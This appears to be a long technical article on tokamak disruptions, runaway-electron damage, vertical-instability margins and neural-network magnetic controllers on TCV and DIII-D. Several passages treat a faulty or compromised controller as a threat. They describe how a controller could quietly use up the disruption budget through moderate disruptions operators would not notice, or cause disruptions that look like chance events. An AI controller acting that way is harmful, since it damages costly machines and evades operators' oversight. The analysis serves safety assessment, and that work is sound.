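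Runaway electrons could carry more than half of ITER's original current. In simulations by Bandaru and colleagues, the runaway current reached up to 9.4 MA but depended heavily on the conditions. For a hot plasma that drifted downwards, it was about 0.003 MA with a small amount of injected neon and 8.5 MA with thirty times as much neon. A severe vertical displacement event therefore doesn't always produce a severe runaway beam.

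Runaway electrons penetrate metal, so the hottest point can be below the surface, and pressure there can blow the material apart. Ratynskaia, Paschalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Thermal resilience of the ITER tungsten first wall to runaway electron impact*, cite the first controlled test on tungsten, in which a tile exploded and released a cloud of debris in the French tokamak WEST in April 2025. For ITER, their model predicts that an intense beam could vaporise several millimetres of tungsten. The beam could also overheat the joint between the tungsten and the water-cooled metal behind it, which could cause a leak.

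### Why the runaway limit depends on the scenario

ITER's usual limit for runaway current is 150 kiloamperes, or 1% of the full plasma current, but no single limit fits every case because the damage depends on how the beam of runaway electrons ends. An instability can scatter the electrons over a large area in about a millisecond, or they can strike a narrow strip of wall for much longer. If the beam ends slowly, its magnetic energy also has time to accelerate the remaining electrons, so more energy reaches the wall.

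Ratynskaia and colleagues estimated the current at which the cooling system would be at risk behind 12 millimetres of tungsten:

| How the beam ends | Runaway current that may put the cooling system at risk |
|---|---|
| Quickly, over a broad area | About 9 MA |
| Slowly, evenly over a full row of wall panels | 1.5–3.7 MA |
| Slowly, on the crest of one panel | 0.3–0.6 MA |

Even the lowest value is at least twice the 150 kA limit, so the limit looks cautious as far as cooling is concerned. The surface could still be damaged, though, and the estimates leave out melt motion and explosions. No experiments show exactly how hot the joint can get before it fails. Pitts, Loarte and colleagues (2026) report that ITER's designers have already responded to studies of this kind by increasing the planned armour thickness where runaway strikes are likely to matter most.

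### The 2026 simulations of ITER

In February 2026, Votta and colleagues studied whether ITER could keep runaway currents low by injecting frozen hydrogen and neon at the start of a disruption. They used a one-dimensional plasma model with new terms for the loss of runaways as the plasma drifts into the wall, the outward drift of injected material, and the gamma rays from a tungsten wall. They also extended the model to prevent unrealistically thin channels of current.

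In simulations of a 15 MA hydrogen plasma, several injection schemes almost eliminated the runaway electrons. In a 15 MA deuterium-tritium plasma, no scheme in the main set brought the runaway current below 2 MA. When the researchers removed tritium decay and gamma rays from the model, some of the same schemes succeeded. ITER's early experiments with hydrogen therefore cannot fully prove that the protection will work with its final fuel.

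The deuterium-tritium results improved when the model also included the flattening of the current profile during a thermal quench, with the runaway current falling by about a factor of ten in many cases. One two-stage injection scheme reduced it to 240 kA, which is above the usual limit but perhaps tolerable if the beam ends favourably. In separate runs, magnetic disturbances of about 0.04% of the main field reduced the runaway current to below 150 kA in all four difficult cases tested.

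Operators cannot choose how much the current profile flattens, and they may be unable to create strong enough disturbances deep inside the plasma. The main results could also be too pessimistic, because they rest on the assumption that fusion continues until the thermal quench ends, whereas a deteriorating plasma may have stopped producing much fusion before the injection. Votta and colleagues conclude that ITER is close to a threshold where a large runaway beam is only marginally avoidable. The consequences of a bad command at full power are therefore hard to predict, even if the mitigation system fires on time.

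### How SPARC compares

SPARC, a compact tokamak from the US company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, faces the same hazards on shorter time scales. In *Runaway electron generation in disruptions mitigated by deuterium and noble gas injection*, Ekmark, Hoppe and colleagues (2025) searched for combinations of injected gases that would keep the runaway current, the heat reaching the wall and the length of the current quench within limits.

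| | ITER | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Full plasma current | 15 MA | 8.7 MA |
| Thermal quench | 1–3 ms | 0.1–1 ms |
| Acceptable current quench | 50–150 ms | 3.2–40 ms |
| Magnetic energy available in a disruption | About 400 MJ inside the vessel | About 52 MJ |
| Runaway current | Limit of 150 kA, depending on the scenario | Below 150 kA ideally; up to 1 MA may be tolerable |

SPARC's lower limit on the duration of the current quench comes from the eddy-current forces that its components are designed to withstand. The upper limit concerns halo currents, as ITER's does, and comes from a database of disruptions on several machines.

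In pure deuterium plasmas, the search found a wide range of acceptable gas mixtures. In deuterium-tritium plasmas, no mixture of injected deuterium and neon within SPARC's design limits met every target, even assuming the plasma absorbs 44% of the injected deuterium. Some mixtures met every target if the limit on runaway current was 1 MA instead of 150 kA. The simulations left out a coil that SPARC will use to drive runaway electrons out of the plasma, which earlier studies suggest can reduce the runaway current by several MA.

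A runaway electron strike on SPARC's wall would damage the tile surfaces and could contaminate later plasmas. It would not cut into a water channel behind the tiles, as it might on ITER, because SPARC's wall has no active cooling.

### How often disruptions happen

Disruption rates depend on the machine and on what its operators are attempting. On JET, the rate fell from about 15% to below 4% as operators improved their plasma scenarios, according to a survey, cited by Xing and colleagues, of 2,309 disruptions at currents above 1 MA. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* reports a rate of 3% to 4% for JET's routine discharges and higher rates under demanding conditions.

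The EXL-50U campaign that Xing and colleagues reported in 2026 had a disruption rate of 38%. Most of these disruptions were vertical displacement events, while excessive radiation caused 13% and locked modes 5%. The campaign included experiments with hydrogen-boron plasmas, beam heating and high-confinement operation, so its rate cannot be compared directly with that of routine JET discharges. The rate is also little evidence about neural networks, because EXL-50U normally uses a PID controller to control the plasma's height. The learned controller had run in only slightly more than ten discharges, too few to show whether it makes disruptions more or less common.

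The tolerable disruption rate will be much lower in a power plant, because a disruption interrupts operation even when mitigation prevents damage. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* cites a finding by Maris and colleagues that even moderate disruption rates could raise the cost of electricity enough to threaten a plant's commercial viability.

### The disruption budget

Engineers design a tokamak to survive a limited number of disruptions, called its disruption budget. The number is limited because repeated heating erodes the wall and repeated forces wear out the structure. ITER's *Disruption mitigation* warns that mechanical strain could shorten the life of the whole machine.

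The budget depends on the severity of disruptions as well as their number. An earlier version of ITER's design basis allowed for 2,600 disruptions with loads that count as normal operation, 400 with heavier loads, and only one or two of the most severe kind. If every disruption fell into the first two groups, in the same proportion as their limits, the combined allowance of 3,000 would last for 75,000 discharges at a 4% disruption rate and about 7,900 at 38%.

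A controller could therefore use up the budget in two ways. It could cause many moderate disruptions, none alarming by itself, or one severe enough to use much of the allowance for the worst kind. A slight increase in moderate disruptions would be harder to notice, especially on an experimental machine where operators already expect some discharges to fail.

ITER will revise its disruption budget as operators learn what real disruptions do. According to Jachmich and colleagues, the first campaign will include deliberate disruptions at gradually increasing currents. During that campaign, the machine will have a temporary wall without active cooling, which makes it safer to study runaway electrons. The final wall will be water-cooled, and its designers plan for only a very small number of severe strikes by runaway electrons.

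### Why there is no runaway nuclear reaction

Runaway electrons are unrelated to a nuclear reaction out of control, though the name can suggest one. Neutrons released by fission can cause further fission, but those from deuterium-tritium fusion escape into the surrounding structures without causing more fusion in the plasma. Fusion continues only while the plasma stays hot and confined, and the thermal quench ends both conditions within milliseconds.

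The plasma also contains little fuel. Its total mass is less than a gram at the density that Bandaru and colleagues use for ITER. A disruption stops the fusion reactions, so a faulty controller cannot make the plasma release more and more fusion energy by disrupting it.

The plasma's heat and the full 1,300 MJ of magnetic energy together come to about 1,650 MJ, roughly the energy in a 50-litre tank of petrol. The plasma itself can release no more than this, but it is enough to damage expensive components. The superconducting magnets store much more energy and have their own protection circuits.

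### Tritium and activated dust

Radioactive material remains in the vessel after fusion stops, including some tritium fuel trapped in the wall and in dust. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years and emits electrons with too little energy to pass through skin, so it is dangerous mainly when people breathe it in, swallow it or absorb it, particularly as tritiated water.

The dust comes from the wall, which erodes during normal operation and can melt or vaporise during a disruption. Neutrons from fusion make the wall material radioactive, so the dust is radioactive too. A disruption can also stir up existing dust, but the dust stays inside the vessel unless something opens a path out.

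Runaway electrons striking the vessel wall could break a cooling channel. Water would then enter the hot vessel and turn to steam, and the rising pressure could push tritium and dust towards any leak. ITER's designers have planned for this accident. Tanks connected to the vessel would condense the steam and limit the pressure, and further barriers separate the vessel from the outside.

ITER's original safety case limited the vessel to about 1 kilogram of tritium and 1 tonne of dust. In ITER's official accident analysis, even the worst scenarios considered, such as a fire in the tritium plant, would not require neighbours to evacuate. The plasma controller does not operate the tritium plant or the barriers around the vessel, so it could not cause that fire by sending wrong commands to the coils. These conclusions apply to ITER's design, and a power plant with a different tritium inventory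 would need its own analysis.

Radioactivity also makes ordinary damage much harder to repair. Once ITER has run with tritium, its vessel will be contaminated, and replacing a melted wall panel will require remotely operated equipment. Ratynskaia and colleagues call the penalty for opening the machine to exchange a panel extremely severe and recommend thicker armour partly for that reason.

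## How wrong commands lead to a disruption

Wrong commands caused disruptions long before tokamaks used neural networks. In *Survey Into the Occurence of Disruptions and their Root Causes at JET*, de Vries, Johnson and colleagues (2010) looked for the root cause of every disruption above 1 MA at JET between 2000 and 2010. Of the about 1,650 unintentional disruptions, control errors directly caused 15.8%, failures of heating and other subsystems 22%, and operators' mistakes 8.3%.

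Whether accidental or deliberate, loss of height control is usually the fastest route to a disruption, and it is also the easiest to calculate.

### The point of no recovery

One equation captures the essentials of height control:

dz/dt = γz − bu

Here z is the plasma's displacement from its target, γ is the growth rate, u is the command to the coil, and b converts the command into a speed. A positive u pushes the plasma down. The power supply can only carry out commands between −u_max and +u_max.

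With no command, the solution is exponential growth, z = z₀e^(γt). If the plasma has moved up, the strongest possible response is u = u_max. The plasma then moves back only if b·u_max is larger than γz, which means only if

z < z* = b·u_max/γ

Beyond z*, the instability moves the plasma outwards faster than the coil can push it back. With the coil at full strength throughout, the solution is

z(t) = z* + (z₀ − z*)e^(γt)

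so the distance between the plasma and z* grows exponentially in whichever direction it starts. A plasma just inside z* returns, slowly at first. A plasma just outside it never does, and a better controller would make no difference, because the calculation already assumes the best possible command.

Suppose that γ is 100 per second and z* is 5 cm, which are round numbers and do not describe a particular machine. If the plasma is 1 cm too high and the controller sends no command, the displacement reaches 5 cm after 16 milliseconds and 10 cm after 23 milliseconds. If the controller resumes correct commands after 10 milliseconds, the displacement is 2.7 cm and the controller can still bring the plasma back, but after 20 milliseconds it is too late.

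A command in the wrong direction leaves less time to recover than a missing one, because the coil adds to the instability. If a sign error made the coil push at full strength the wrong way, the same plasma would reach 5 cm in about 5 milliseconds. Whether feedback can repair an error depends on how far the plasma has moved when correct commands resume, so a short, strong error can do as much harm as a longer, weak one.

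### Growth rates on real machines

Growth rates differ by a factor of several hundred between machines and also vary with plasma shape. The ranges below for ITER, KSTAR, DIII-D and NSTX-U (the upgraded version of Princeton's NSTX) are samples from *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (2026). The figures for Alcator C-Mod, a former tokamak at MIT, come from *Experimental Vertical Stability Studies for ITER Performance and Design Guidance*, by Humphreys, Casper and colleagues. Nelson, Garnier and colleagues calculated those for SPARC in *Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak* (2024), and Kumar and colleagues obtained those for ARC from simulations. The TCV range comes from the experiments with a learned controller described earlier.

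| Machine | Growth rate (per second) | Time for an uncorrected displacement to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (simulated) | 1.8–11 | 0.2–1.3 s |
| ITER | 5–20 | 115–460 ms |
| KSTAR | 20 | 115 ms |
| SPARC (calculated) | About 30–100 | 23–77 ms |
| NSTX-U | 30–120 | 19–77 ms |
| DIII-D | 100–400 | 6–23 ms |
| Alcator C-Mod | 210–410 | 6–11 ms |
| TCV | 150–1,400 | 2–15 ms |

Large machines and those with thick walls tend to have slower growth, because the currents induced in the wall are stronger or last longer. A machine with a low growth rate can still be hard to control, because b·u_max matters as much as γ in the simple model. TCV has held plasmas with growth rates of 1,400 per second, while the simulated ARC controller lost control of one at 11 per second, because ARC's coils are far from the plasma and the simulation limited their voltage to 500 volts.

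Slow growth gives protection systems more time. In their ITER simulations, Bandaru and colleagues assumed that the control system would detect a vertical displacement event once the plasma had drifted 20 cm, and that injected material would arrive 50 milliseconds later. At ITER's published growth rates, the displacement would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 during those 50 milliseconds.

### What the circuit model adds

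The simple model takes γ as given. A rigid-plasma circuit model calculates γ by treating the plasma as a pattern of current that can move but not change shape, and the coils and vessel as electrical circuits around it. The plasma has so little mass that the model assumes the forces on it balance at every instant.

The version in Favez, Lister and colleagues (2005), in *Improving tokamak vertical position control in the presence of power supply voltage saturation*, is simple enough to solve by hand if the wall is a single circuit and the coil currents stay constant. The force balance and the wall circuit are then

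αz + MI = 0

L dI/dt + RI + M dz/dt = 0

where I is the current in the wall, L and R are the wall's inductance and resistance, M is the strength of its coupling to the plasma's motion, and z is the displacement multiplied by the plasma current. The constant α describes how strongly the shaping field pulls a displaced plasma further away, and it increases as the coils stretch the plasma more. Eliminating z gives a current that grows at the rate

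γ = (R/L) · α/(α_c − α), with α_c = M²/L

At half the critical value α_c, the growth rate equals R/L, the rate at which currents in the wall decay. At 90% of α_c it is nine times as high. A small increase in elongation near the limit can therefore make the plasma much harder to control. At α_c the wall no longer slows the plasma, and the model fails because it leaves out the plasma's mass.

Realistic models have many more circuits. Xing and colleagues used 386 variables for EXL-50U. Favez and colleagues point out that linear models of this kind still have only one growing solution, and they show that it has a point of no recovery like the one in the simple model. However, the quantity that must stay within the limit is a weighted combination of the plasma's position and all the currents. They call this quantity the unstable state, and they looked for a physical meaning for it but found none.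 If the currents around two plasmas at the same height differ, one plasma can be recoverable when the other is not, so an alarm based on height alone marks the point of no recovery only roughly.

A wrong command can also affect the plasma after it has been corrected. Voltage changes the current in a coil gradually, so a wrong voltage leaves a wrong current behind. That current can keep pushing the plasma the wrong way until the correct voltage has reversed the change.

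Favez and colleagues also distinguish between the theoretical limit and what a given controller achieves. No controller can recover a plasma from outside the limit, but many ordinary controllers fail well inside it because they use part of the available voltage for other things, such as damping motions that would die out by themselves. On a model of ITER, they tested a modified controller that gives priority to the unstable state as the limit approaches. A learned controller could also have a smaller recoverable region than the hardware allows, and this would not show up in its average accuracy near the target.

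### When another coil takes up the margin

The command that causes a loss of height control need not come from the height controller. Coils that shape the plasma can also push it up or down. If they add a push d to the simple model, the equation becomes dz/dt = γz − bu + d, and the point of no recovery moves to

z* = (b·u_max − d)/γ

If the shape coils push a plasma hard enough, it can become unrecoverable before it moves. Schuster, Walker and colleagues (2005), in *Plasma vertical stabilization with actuation constraints in the DIII-D tokamak*, identified this risk in the machine's two-loop design. They proposed a "watch-dog" function that would continually reduce the shape controller's voltage demands when these threatened the height controller's margin. They also added a compensator that takes over from the normal height controller near the limit.

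The scheme kept the plasma stable in simulations with limited coil voltages. It relies on an estimate of the unstable state, because no sensor measures it directly, so a bad estimate could stop the compensator from working. A learned shape controller could stay within every voltage limit on its own coils and still use up the margin that another control loop needs.

### How far a real plasma can drift

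Experimenters can test how far the plasma can drift and still be recovered. They switch off height control, let the plasma drift, and then apply the strongest correction. The largest drift they can reverse is called the maximum controllable displacement. To compare machines, they divide it by the minor radius, which is half the width of the plasma's cross-section.

Humphreys and colleagues combined calculations and experiments from several tokamaks. On DIII-D and Alcator C-Mod, loss of control was certain when the calculated value fell to about 2% of the minor radius, and control was marginal at 4%. Both machines often ran without trouble at 5% to 10%. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat values above 5% as safe and values above 10% as robust.

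A plasma needs this much margin because measurements of its height are noisy and instabilities can move it. The noise is typically 0.5% to 1% of the minor radius. On JET, bursts at the plasma's edge have shifted the plasma by 5% to 10%, according to Nelson and colleagues. A controller error that uses up half the margin may have no visible effect until one of these ordinary disturbances occurs.

The margin can also shrink faster than the simple formula predicts. In calculations for Alcator C-Mod, an increase in growth rate from 210 to 410 per second reduced the maximum controllable displacement from 2.8 cm to 0.8 cm. Changing only γ in the formula for z* would have reduced the displacement to about 1.4 cm.

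Calculated margins can also be too optimistic. On NSTX, experimenters could reverse drifts of only 15 to 24 cm, while the model predicted about 40 cm. Humphreys and colleagues suspect that the model misrepresented the wall's complicated structure and missed effects of the plasma striking it. According to *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U*, rigid-plasma models tend to underestimate growth rates by a factor of 1.5 to 2. A controller trained on such a model would learn from simulated plasmas that are easier to control than real ones.

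The controller must return a displaced plasma to its target without letting it touch the wall on the way. SPARC's calculated maximum controllable displacement is 6% to 7% of its minor radius, or about 3.5 cm, but a plasma recovering from that far would probably touch the wall. Nelson and colleagues therefore required simulated plasmas displaced by 2.85 cm to return to the midplane while staying at least 1 cm from the wall. With a current limit of 20,000 amperes in the height-control coils, the controller met this requirement for every plasma tested. With a limit of 15,000 amperes, it failed for several of those with the highest growth rates.

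### Late commands and combined faults

A correct command can fail if it arrives late. If the response takes a time T, the plasma drifts freely until then, so the largest recoverable starting displacement falls from z* to

z*·e^(−γT)

In the illustrative example, a delay of 1 millisecond reduces it from 5 cm to 4.5 cm, and a delay of 10 milliseconds reduces it to 1.8 cm. The formula that Humphreys and colleagues derive from the circuit equations contains the same exponential factor. As a rule of thumb, the NSTX-U tutorial recommends delays 30 to 100 times shorter than the growth time, 1/γ. At a growth rate of 100 per second, this means a total delay of 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds for sensors, computers and power supplies.

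Higher voltage can partly make up for delay. In simulations of SPARC, the controller stabilized every plasma with a 0.2-millisecond sensor filter if the coils had at least 300 volts available. With a 1-millisecond filter, it needed about 450 volts. A slow neural network could therefore work in a test with plenty of voltage but fail when the power supply is weaker.

Kumar and colleagues found this kind of interaction in their simulations of ARC. Limiting the coils to 200 volts instead of 500 left control marginal, and a short measurement delay was tolerable, but the two together caused a loss of control. Control also failed when a slower power supply was combined with a 3-millisecond delay, although neither caused a failure alone.

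The simple model would not have predicted this, because a 3-millisecond delay is tiny compared with ARC's baseline growth time of about 240 milliseconds. The controller was using outdated estimates of how each coil affects the plasma, and its small errors accumulated over hundreds of cycles. Tests that introduce one fault at a time would miss such failures. The voltages and delays in these simulations are representative values, not figures from ARC's engineering design, so the pattern is more informative than the exact thresholds.

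### A correct height can hide a dangerous plasma

Most height controllers monitor the plasma's position but do not directly measure its growth rate. The growth rate can rise while the plasma stays exactly on target, for example if the plasma becomes taller or its current becomes more concentrated in the centre.

In the ARC simulations, concentrating the current alone raised the growth rate from 4.2 to 6.1 per second, and increasing the elongation alone from 1.80 to 1.90 raised it to 7.8. With both changes it reached 11.2, and the plasma moved by more than 8% of its minor radius within 0.8 seconds, even with the controller correcting its position. According to the simple formula, the two changes would have brought the point of no recovery more than 60% closer before the plasma moved vertically at all.

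A supervisory controller could create this danger by requesting heating or a shape that makes the plasma less stable, even if it never commands the height-control coils. Kumar and colleagues propose controlling the growth rate directly, using a neural network to estimate it. The network's estimates became unreliable near an elongation of 1.90, which was at the edge of its training data and was also where control was hardest.

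In the same simulations, feedback could correct some disturbances but not others. A sudden error of 5,000 amperes in one coil moved the plasma by less than 1% of its minor radius, and the controller corrected it within 0.2 seconds. The controller also recovered from a moderate sudden change in the current profile. When that change was two and a half times as large, one coil immediately reached its voltage limit, and the plasma moved by more than 6% of its minor radius within 0.4 seconds.

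### Slower routes

On JET, loss of height control before the thermal quench was the last step in only 3.9% of unintentional disruptions. Radiation from the plasma's edge accounted for 51.8% and locked modes for 20.1%. On EXL-50U, most disruptions were vertical displacement events, but the difference may be partly due to how the term is defined. *Vertical Displacement Events in Shaped Tokamaks* (2018) uses it for any uncontrolled vertical motion that ends at the wall, including motion that follows a thermal quench, which the JET survey left out.

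The slower routes to a disruption usually involve several steps, which together last from a few milliseconds to several seconds. De Vries and colleagues often found control problems in the middle of this sequence as well as at the start.

#### Contact with the wall

A wrong shape command, or a correct command based on a wrong reconstruction, can push the plasma against the wall. The wall then releases gas and impurities, which radiate heat away and cool the plasma's edge. This can lead to a radiative collapse, in which the plasma loses heat faster than heating can replace it.

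Contact also narrows the plasma, which lowers the safety factor q, the number of times a field line goes round the ring the long way for each turn the short way. If the current is fixed and the cross-section is roughly circular, q at the edge is proportional to the square of the minor radius, so losing 10% of the radius lowers q by 19%. As q at the edge approaches 2, a large instability can end the discharge. This was the last step in 2.5% of unintentional JET disruptions.

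SPARC needs a gap of only about 2 cm between the plasma and the outer wall, because its heating antennas work best close to the plasma. Nelson and colleagues simulated sudden drops of 10% in the plasma's pressure, 10% in the concentration of its current, and 1% in the current itself. The plasma moved less than a millimetre vertically but 1 to 2 cm sideways. A controller that performs well only on vertical position could still let such a plasma hit the wall.

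#### Too much or too little density

If a controller requests too much gas, the plasma's density rises and its edge radiates more. The edge cools, the current retreats towards the centre, and the new current profile can become unstable. A common guide to the highest safe density is the Greenwald limit:

n_G = I_p/(πa²)

where I_p is the plasma current in MA, a is the minor radius in metres, and n_G is in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre. For ITER at 15 MA, with a minor radius of 2 metres, it is about 1.2.

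Few JET disruptions happened during steady operation at this density limit. Many more happened after the heating was shut down while the density was still high. A gas request that was reasonable when the controller made it can therefore become dangerous if the heating stops, either because the controller doesn't command it or because the heating system doesn't carry out the command.

Too little gas is also dangerous. At low density, small imperfections in the magnetic field can create locked modes. Such locked modes were the last step in 10.3% of JET's unintentional disruptions, so commanding less gas is not always safe.

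The safe range also depends on the wall. *The influence of an ITER-like wall on disruptions at JET* reports that JET's disruption rate rose from 3.4% to 10% when it began operating with a new metal wall. The paper attributes the rise mainly to radiation from the core, problems with density control and locked modes. A controller trained on data from before such a change could repeat commands that are no longer safe.

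#### Unstable current and pressure profiles

Heating beams and microwaves change how pressure and current are distributed in the plasma. Some distributions allow instabilities called tearing modes to grow. Tearing modes form magnetic islands, which are separate bundles of field lines through which heat escapes easily.

The pressure inside a magnetic island becomes nearly uniform. In a hot plasma, differences in pressure drive part of the current, so the island loses some of its current, which makes it grow further. Physicists call this a neoclassical tearing mode. As the island grows, its interaction with the wall can slow its rotation until it locks in place, and a disruption often follows.

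Neoclassical tearing modes were the most common root cause of disruptions in the JET survey, which classed them as physics problems rather than control errors. The distinction is less clear for a supervisory controller that chooses the heating. If it repeatedly chose profiles close to the stability limit, the resulting disruptions could look like chance events in the plasma.

A controller usually has more time to correct the plasma's profiles than its vertical position. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* gives a timescale of over 100 milliseconds for profile control. Very steep pressure profiles are an exception. On JET, plasmas with an internal layer that held heat unusually well could disrupt too quickly for a clear early warning.

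#### A badly managed ramp-down

Ending a discharge is difficult because current, density, heating and shape all have to change together. The Greenwald limit on density is proportional to the current, so halving the current in a plasma of the same size halves the maximum density. But if the density falls too far, locked modes become more likely.

The plasma's height also often becomes harder to control during the ramp-down. The current tends to concentrate in the centre, and the plasma may pull away from the wall that slows its motion. For some possible ramp-down shapes on SPARC, Nelson and colleagues calculated that the vertical instability would have growth rates above 100 per second. A controller that works well at full current may therefore fail during the ramp-down, as the learned controller on EXL-50U began to do.

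Stopping early can also lead to a disruption. De Vries and colleagues found a recurring chain of events on JET in which the protection system detected a locked mode and began an emergency shutdown. The shutdown caused errors in shape and density control, which led to a radiative collapse. They concluded that emergency shutdowns reduced the effects of disruptions, but that better-controlled shutdowns might have prevented some of them. A false alarm from a faulty or compromised predictor could start a similar chain in a healthy plasma.

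### Timescales and warning signs

The table combines the growth rates above with the JET survey and DIII-D's real-time measurements. The timescales for the slower routes are approximate because the survey gives a single range for all chains together rather than one for each route.

| Route | Commands that can start it | Approximate timescale | Measurements that reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of height control | Wrong, weak, late or missing coil voltages; shape commands that use up the margin | Tenfold growth in 2 ms on TCV, 115–460 ms on ITER | Height and vertical speed from magnetic sensors; coil voltages and currents near their limits; estimated growth rate |
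| Contact with the wall | Wrong shape or position targets; correct targets with a wrong reconstruction | Milliseconds to reach the wall; up to seconds for a radiative collapse | Gap between plasma and wall; radiation; hot spots on the wall |
| Excess density | Too much gas; loss of heating at high density | Tens of milliseconds to seconds | Density from laser interferometers; radiation; temperature profile |
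| Too little density | Too little gas, or gas reduced too early in the ramp-down | Tens of milliseconds to seconds | Density; magnetic signals from a mode that doesn't rotate |
| Tearing modes | Heating or current drive that produces an unstable profile | Usually 100 ms or more for the profile to change; the mode can then lock and disrupt faster | Current and pressure profiles; magnetic signals from a rotating mode, then a locked one |
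| Badly managed ramp-down | Current, density, heating or shape changed in the wrong order or at the wrong speed | Up to seconds overall; tens of milliseconds if height control fails | Plasma current compared with density; concentration of the current; shape; estimated growth rate |

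## Learned controllers that command the magnetic coils

Researchers have used neural networks to directly control the magnetic coils on several tokamaks, including TCV, DIII-D, EAST and EXL-50U. On all four, a network trained in simulation held a real plasma, for 0.2 to 3 seconds in most tests. During these experiments, a plasma swelled towards the wall and a coil current rose high enough to trip a protection system. These errors show how a learned controller can go wrong even when nobody has tampered with it.

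### Training in a simulated tokamak

Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, trained the DIII-D networks and tested them with researchers from General Atomics and the University of California San Diego. At each step, its simulator, NSFsim, solves the Grad-Shafranov equation to find the plasma's position and shape for given currents in the coils and vessel. It also calculates how heat and particles spread from the centre of the plasma to the edge, which determines the pressure. Pressure affects the shape because a plasma at higher pressure pushes outwards harder, and the coils have to hold it back.

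NSFsim also models DIII-D's choppers and power supplies because the network outputs chopper commands rather than voltages. Without this model, the network would learn the wrong relation between its commands and the currents they produce.

Each practice run, or episode, starts from a plasma state that Subbotin and colleagues took from a real discharge. For the first network, they used 119 such states from five discharges. The network has to hold the plasma in one chosen shape for up to a second, and the episode ends early if the plasma strays more than 16 cm from that shape.

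If every episode had the same conditions, the network could learn commands that work only in those conditions. The researchers therefore varied the starting state at random and added noise to the readings, based on the noise they found in real signals:

| Quantity | Variation in training |
|---|---|
| Temperature at the plasma's centre | 12–58 million °C |
| Temperature at the plasma's edge | 0.1–3.5 million °C |
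| Effective charge of the nuclei, a measure of impurities | 1–4 |
| Starting currents in the coils | ±100 A |
| Noise on magnetic probes | 0.01 millitesla (standard deviation) |
| Noise on flux loops | 0.01 milliweber (standard deviation) |
| Noise on coil current readings | 100 A (standard deviation) |

According to Subbotin and colleagues, these ranges define where the controller should work robustly. It may still work outside them, but less precisely.

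A network needed about 500,000 steps of 1 millisecond to learn its task, or roughly eight minutes of simulated plasma. This took less than 24 hours on 512 processor threads. On the real machine, the network runs every 250 microseconds, four times as often as in training. It has no memory of earlier steps, so running it more often only updates its command sooner. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on DIII-D, reports no loss of performance from the same change.

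### The reward and the two networks

The DIII-D reward scores three distances: from the plasma's boundary to the target boundary, from its centre to the target centre, and from its X-point to the target X-point. The score for a distance Δ is

r = 2 / (1 + 19^(Δ / 8 cm))

A perfect match scores 1, an error of 1.5 cm scores about 0.73, and an error of 8 cm scores 0.1. The training software then combines the three scores so that the lowest counts most. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 combine to about 0.35, although their ordinary average is 0.7. Placing the boundary perfectly therefore adds little to the combined score if the X-point is far from its target.

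Training uses two networks. The policy network, or actor, outputs 18 chopper commands from 132 inputs, mainly noisy readings from the probes, flux loops and coils. It has one hidden layer of 256 units and about 38,000 weights, few enough that the control computer can run it in a fraction of a cycle.

The second network, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from a given command, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to favour commands with higher predicted reward. The critic is nearly four times as large as the policy and receives information that no sensor provides, such as noise-free readings, the exact plasma boundary and how fast each quantity is changing. This extra information cut training time by about half. Only the policy runs on the tokamak, so the critic's size and extra inputs don't matter there.

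The training algorithm also gives less weight to rewards that lie further in the future. At DIII-D, each reward counts for 90% as much as one a step earlier, which gives a planning horizon of about

1 ms / (1 − 0.9) = 10 ms

This suits an instability that grows within milliseconds, but it does little to train the network to avoid a problem that builds up over seconds, such as a coil current slowly approaching its limit, unless the reward penalises the early signs.

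### The first experiments, on TCV

The method dates from the TCV experiments of 2022, when a network trained by reinforcement learning first controlled a tokamak's magnets. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained the networks. A conventional controller formed the plasma and, in the basic test, handed all 19 control coils to the network 87 milliseconds into the discharge. After that, no conventional controller helped the network stabilise the plasma's height.

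In this test, the network raised the plasma current, stretched the plasma, moved it vertically by 10 cm, formed an X-point and reduced the current again. Degrave and colleagues measured its accuracy over 0.9 seconds and then tried harder shapes, each with its own network:

| Experiment on TCV | Typical shape error | Typical error in plasma current |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence | 0.75 cm | 0.6 kA |
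| Very tall plasma, elongation 1.9 | 1.6 cm | 1.2 kA |
| ITER-like shape with beam heating | 1.4 cm | 2.6 kA |
| Cross-section pointing the opposite way from the usual D shape | 1.3 cm | 3.5 kA |
| "Snowflake", with two X-points close together | 0.65 cm | 0.5 kA |

The errors are root-mean-square values. The plasma's actual shape came from a reconstruction accurate only to about 1 cm, so the smallest errors are uncertain. In another experiment, a network held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds.

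Unlike NSFsim, TCV's simulator did not calculate how heat spreads through the plasma, so the researchers varied the pressure and the concentration of the current at random. Training usually took one to three days with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

A network can satisfy its reward in ways its designers did not request. When Degrave and colleagues rewarded a network only for achieving a certain position and plasma current, it made the plasma less elongated, a sensible solution that removed the vertical instability altogether.

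### Switching off the fast vertical loop on DIII-D

In the first DIII-D test, the network controlled the shape while the conventional 20 kHz loop helped hold the plasma's height. In the next discharge, the network had control for 3 seconds, three times as long as a training episode. The team switched off the 20 kHz loop 3 seconds into the discharge, and the quality of control stayed the same until the end.

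This is plausible given DIII-D's usual growth rates of 100 to 400 per second. At those rates, an uncorrected displacement grows by 3% to 11% between consecutive commands from the network. On TCV, it grew by as much as 15%. However, one cannot tell from a steady plasma how large a displacement the network could have reversed.

The clearest error also occurred in this discharge, when the plasma's outer boundary moved much closer to the wall while its centre stayed on target. Subbotin and colleagues found that the plasma had expanded for two reasons. It had more heating, and therefore higher pressure, than the plasma on which they had based the training, and the network produced 15% too little total current in the shaping coils. An alarm that monitored only the height of the plasma's centre would have missed the error.

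The simulator could calculate pressure, but the training episodes did not cover the range of pressures well. To save computing time, the researchers left out external heating and instead started episodes at different temperatures. Without heating, the simulated plasma cooled during each episode, so the network had little practice controlling plasma that stayed hot. The network's errors in the plasma's shape and centre were below 2 cm at low pressure and increased as the pressure rose.

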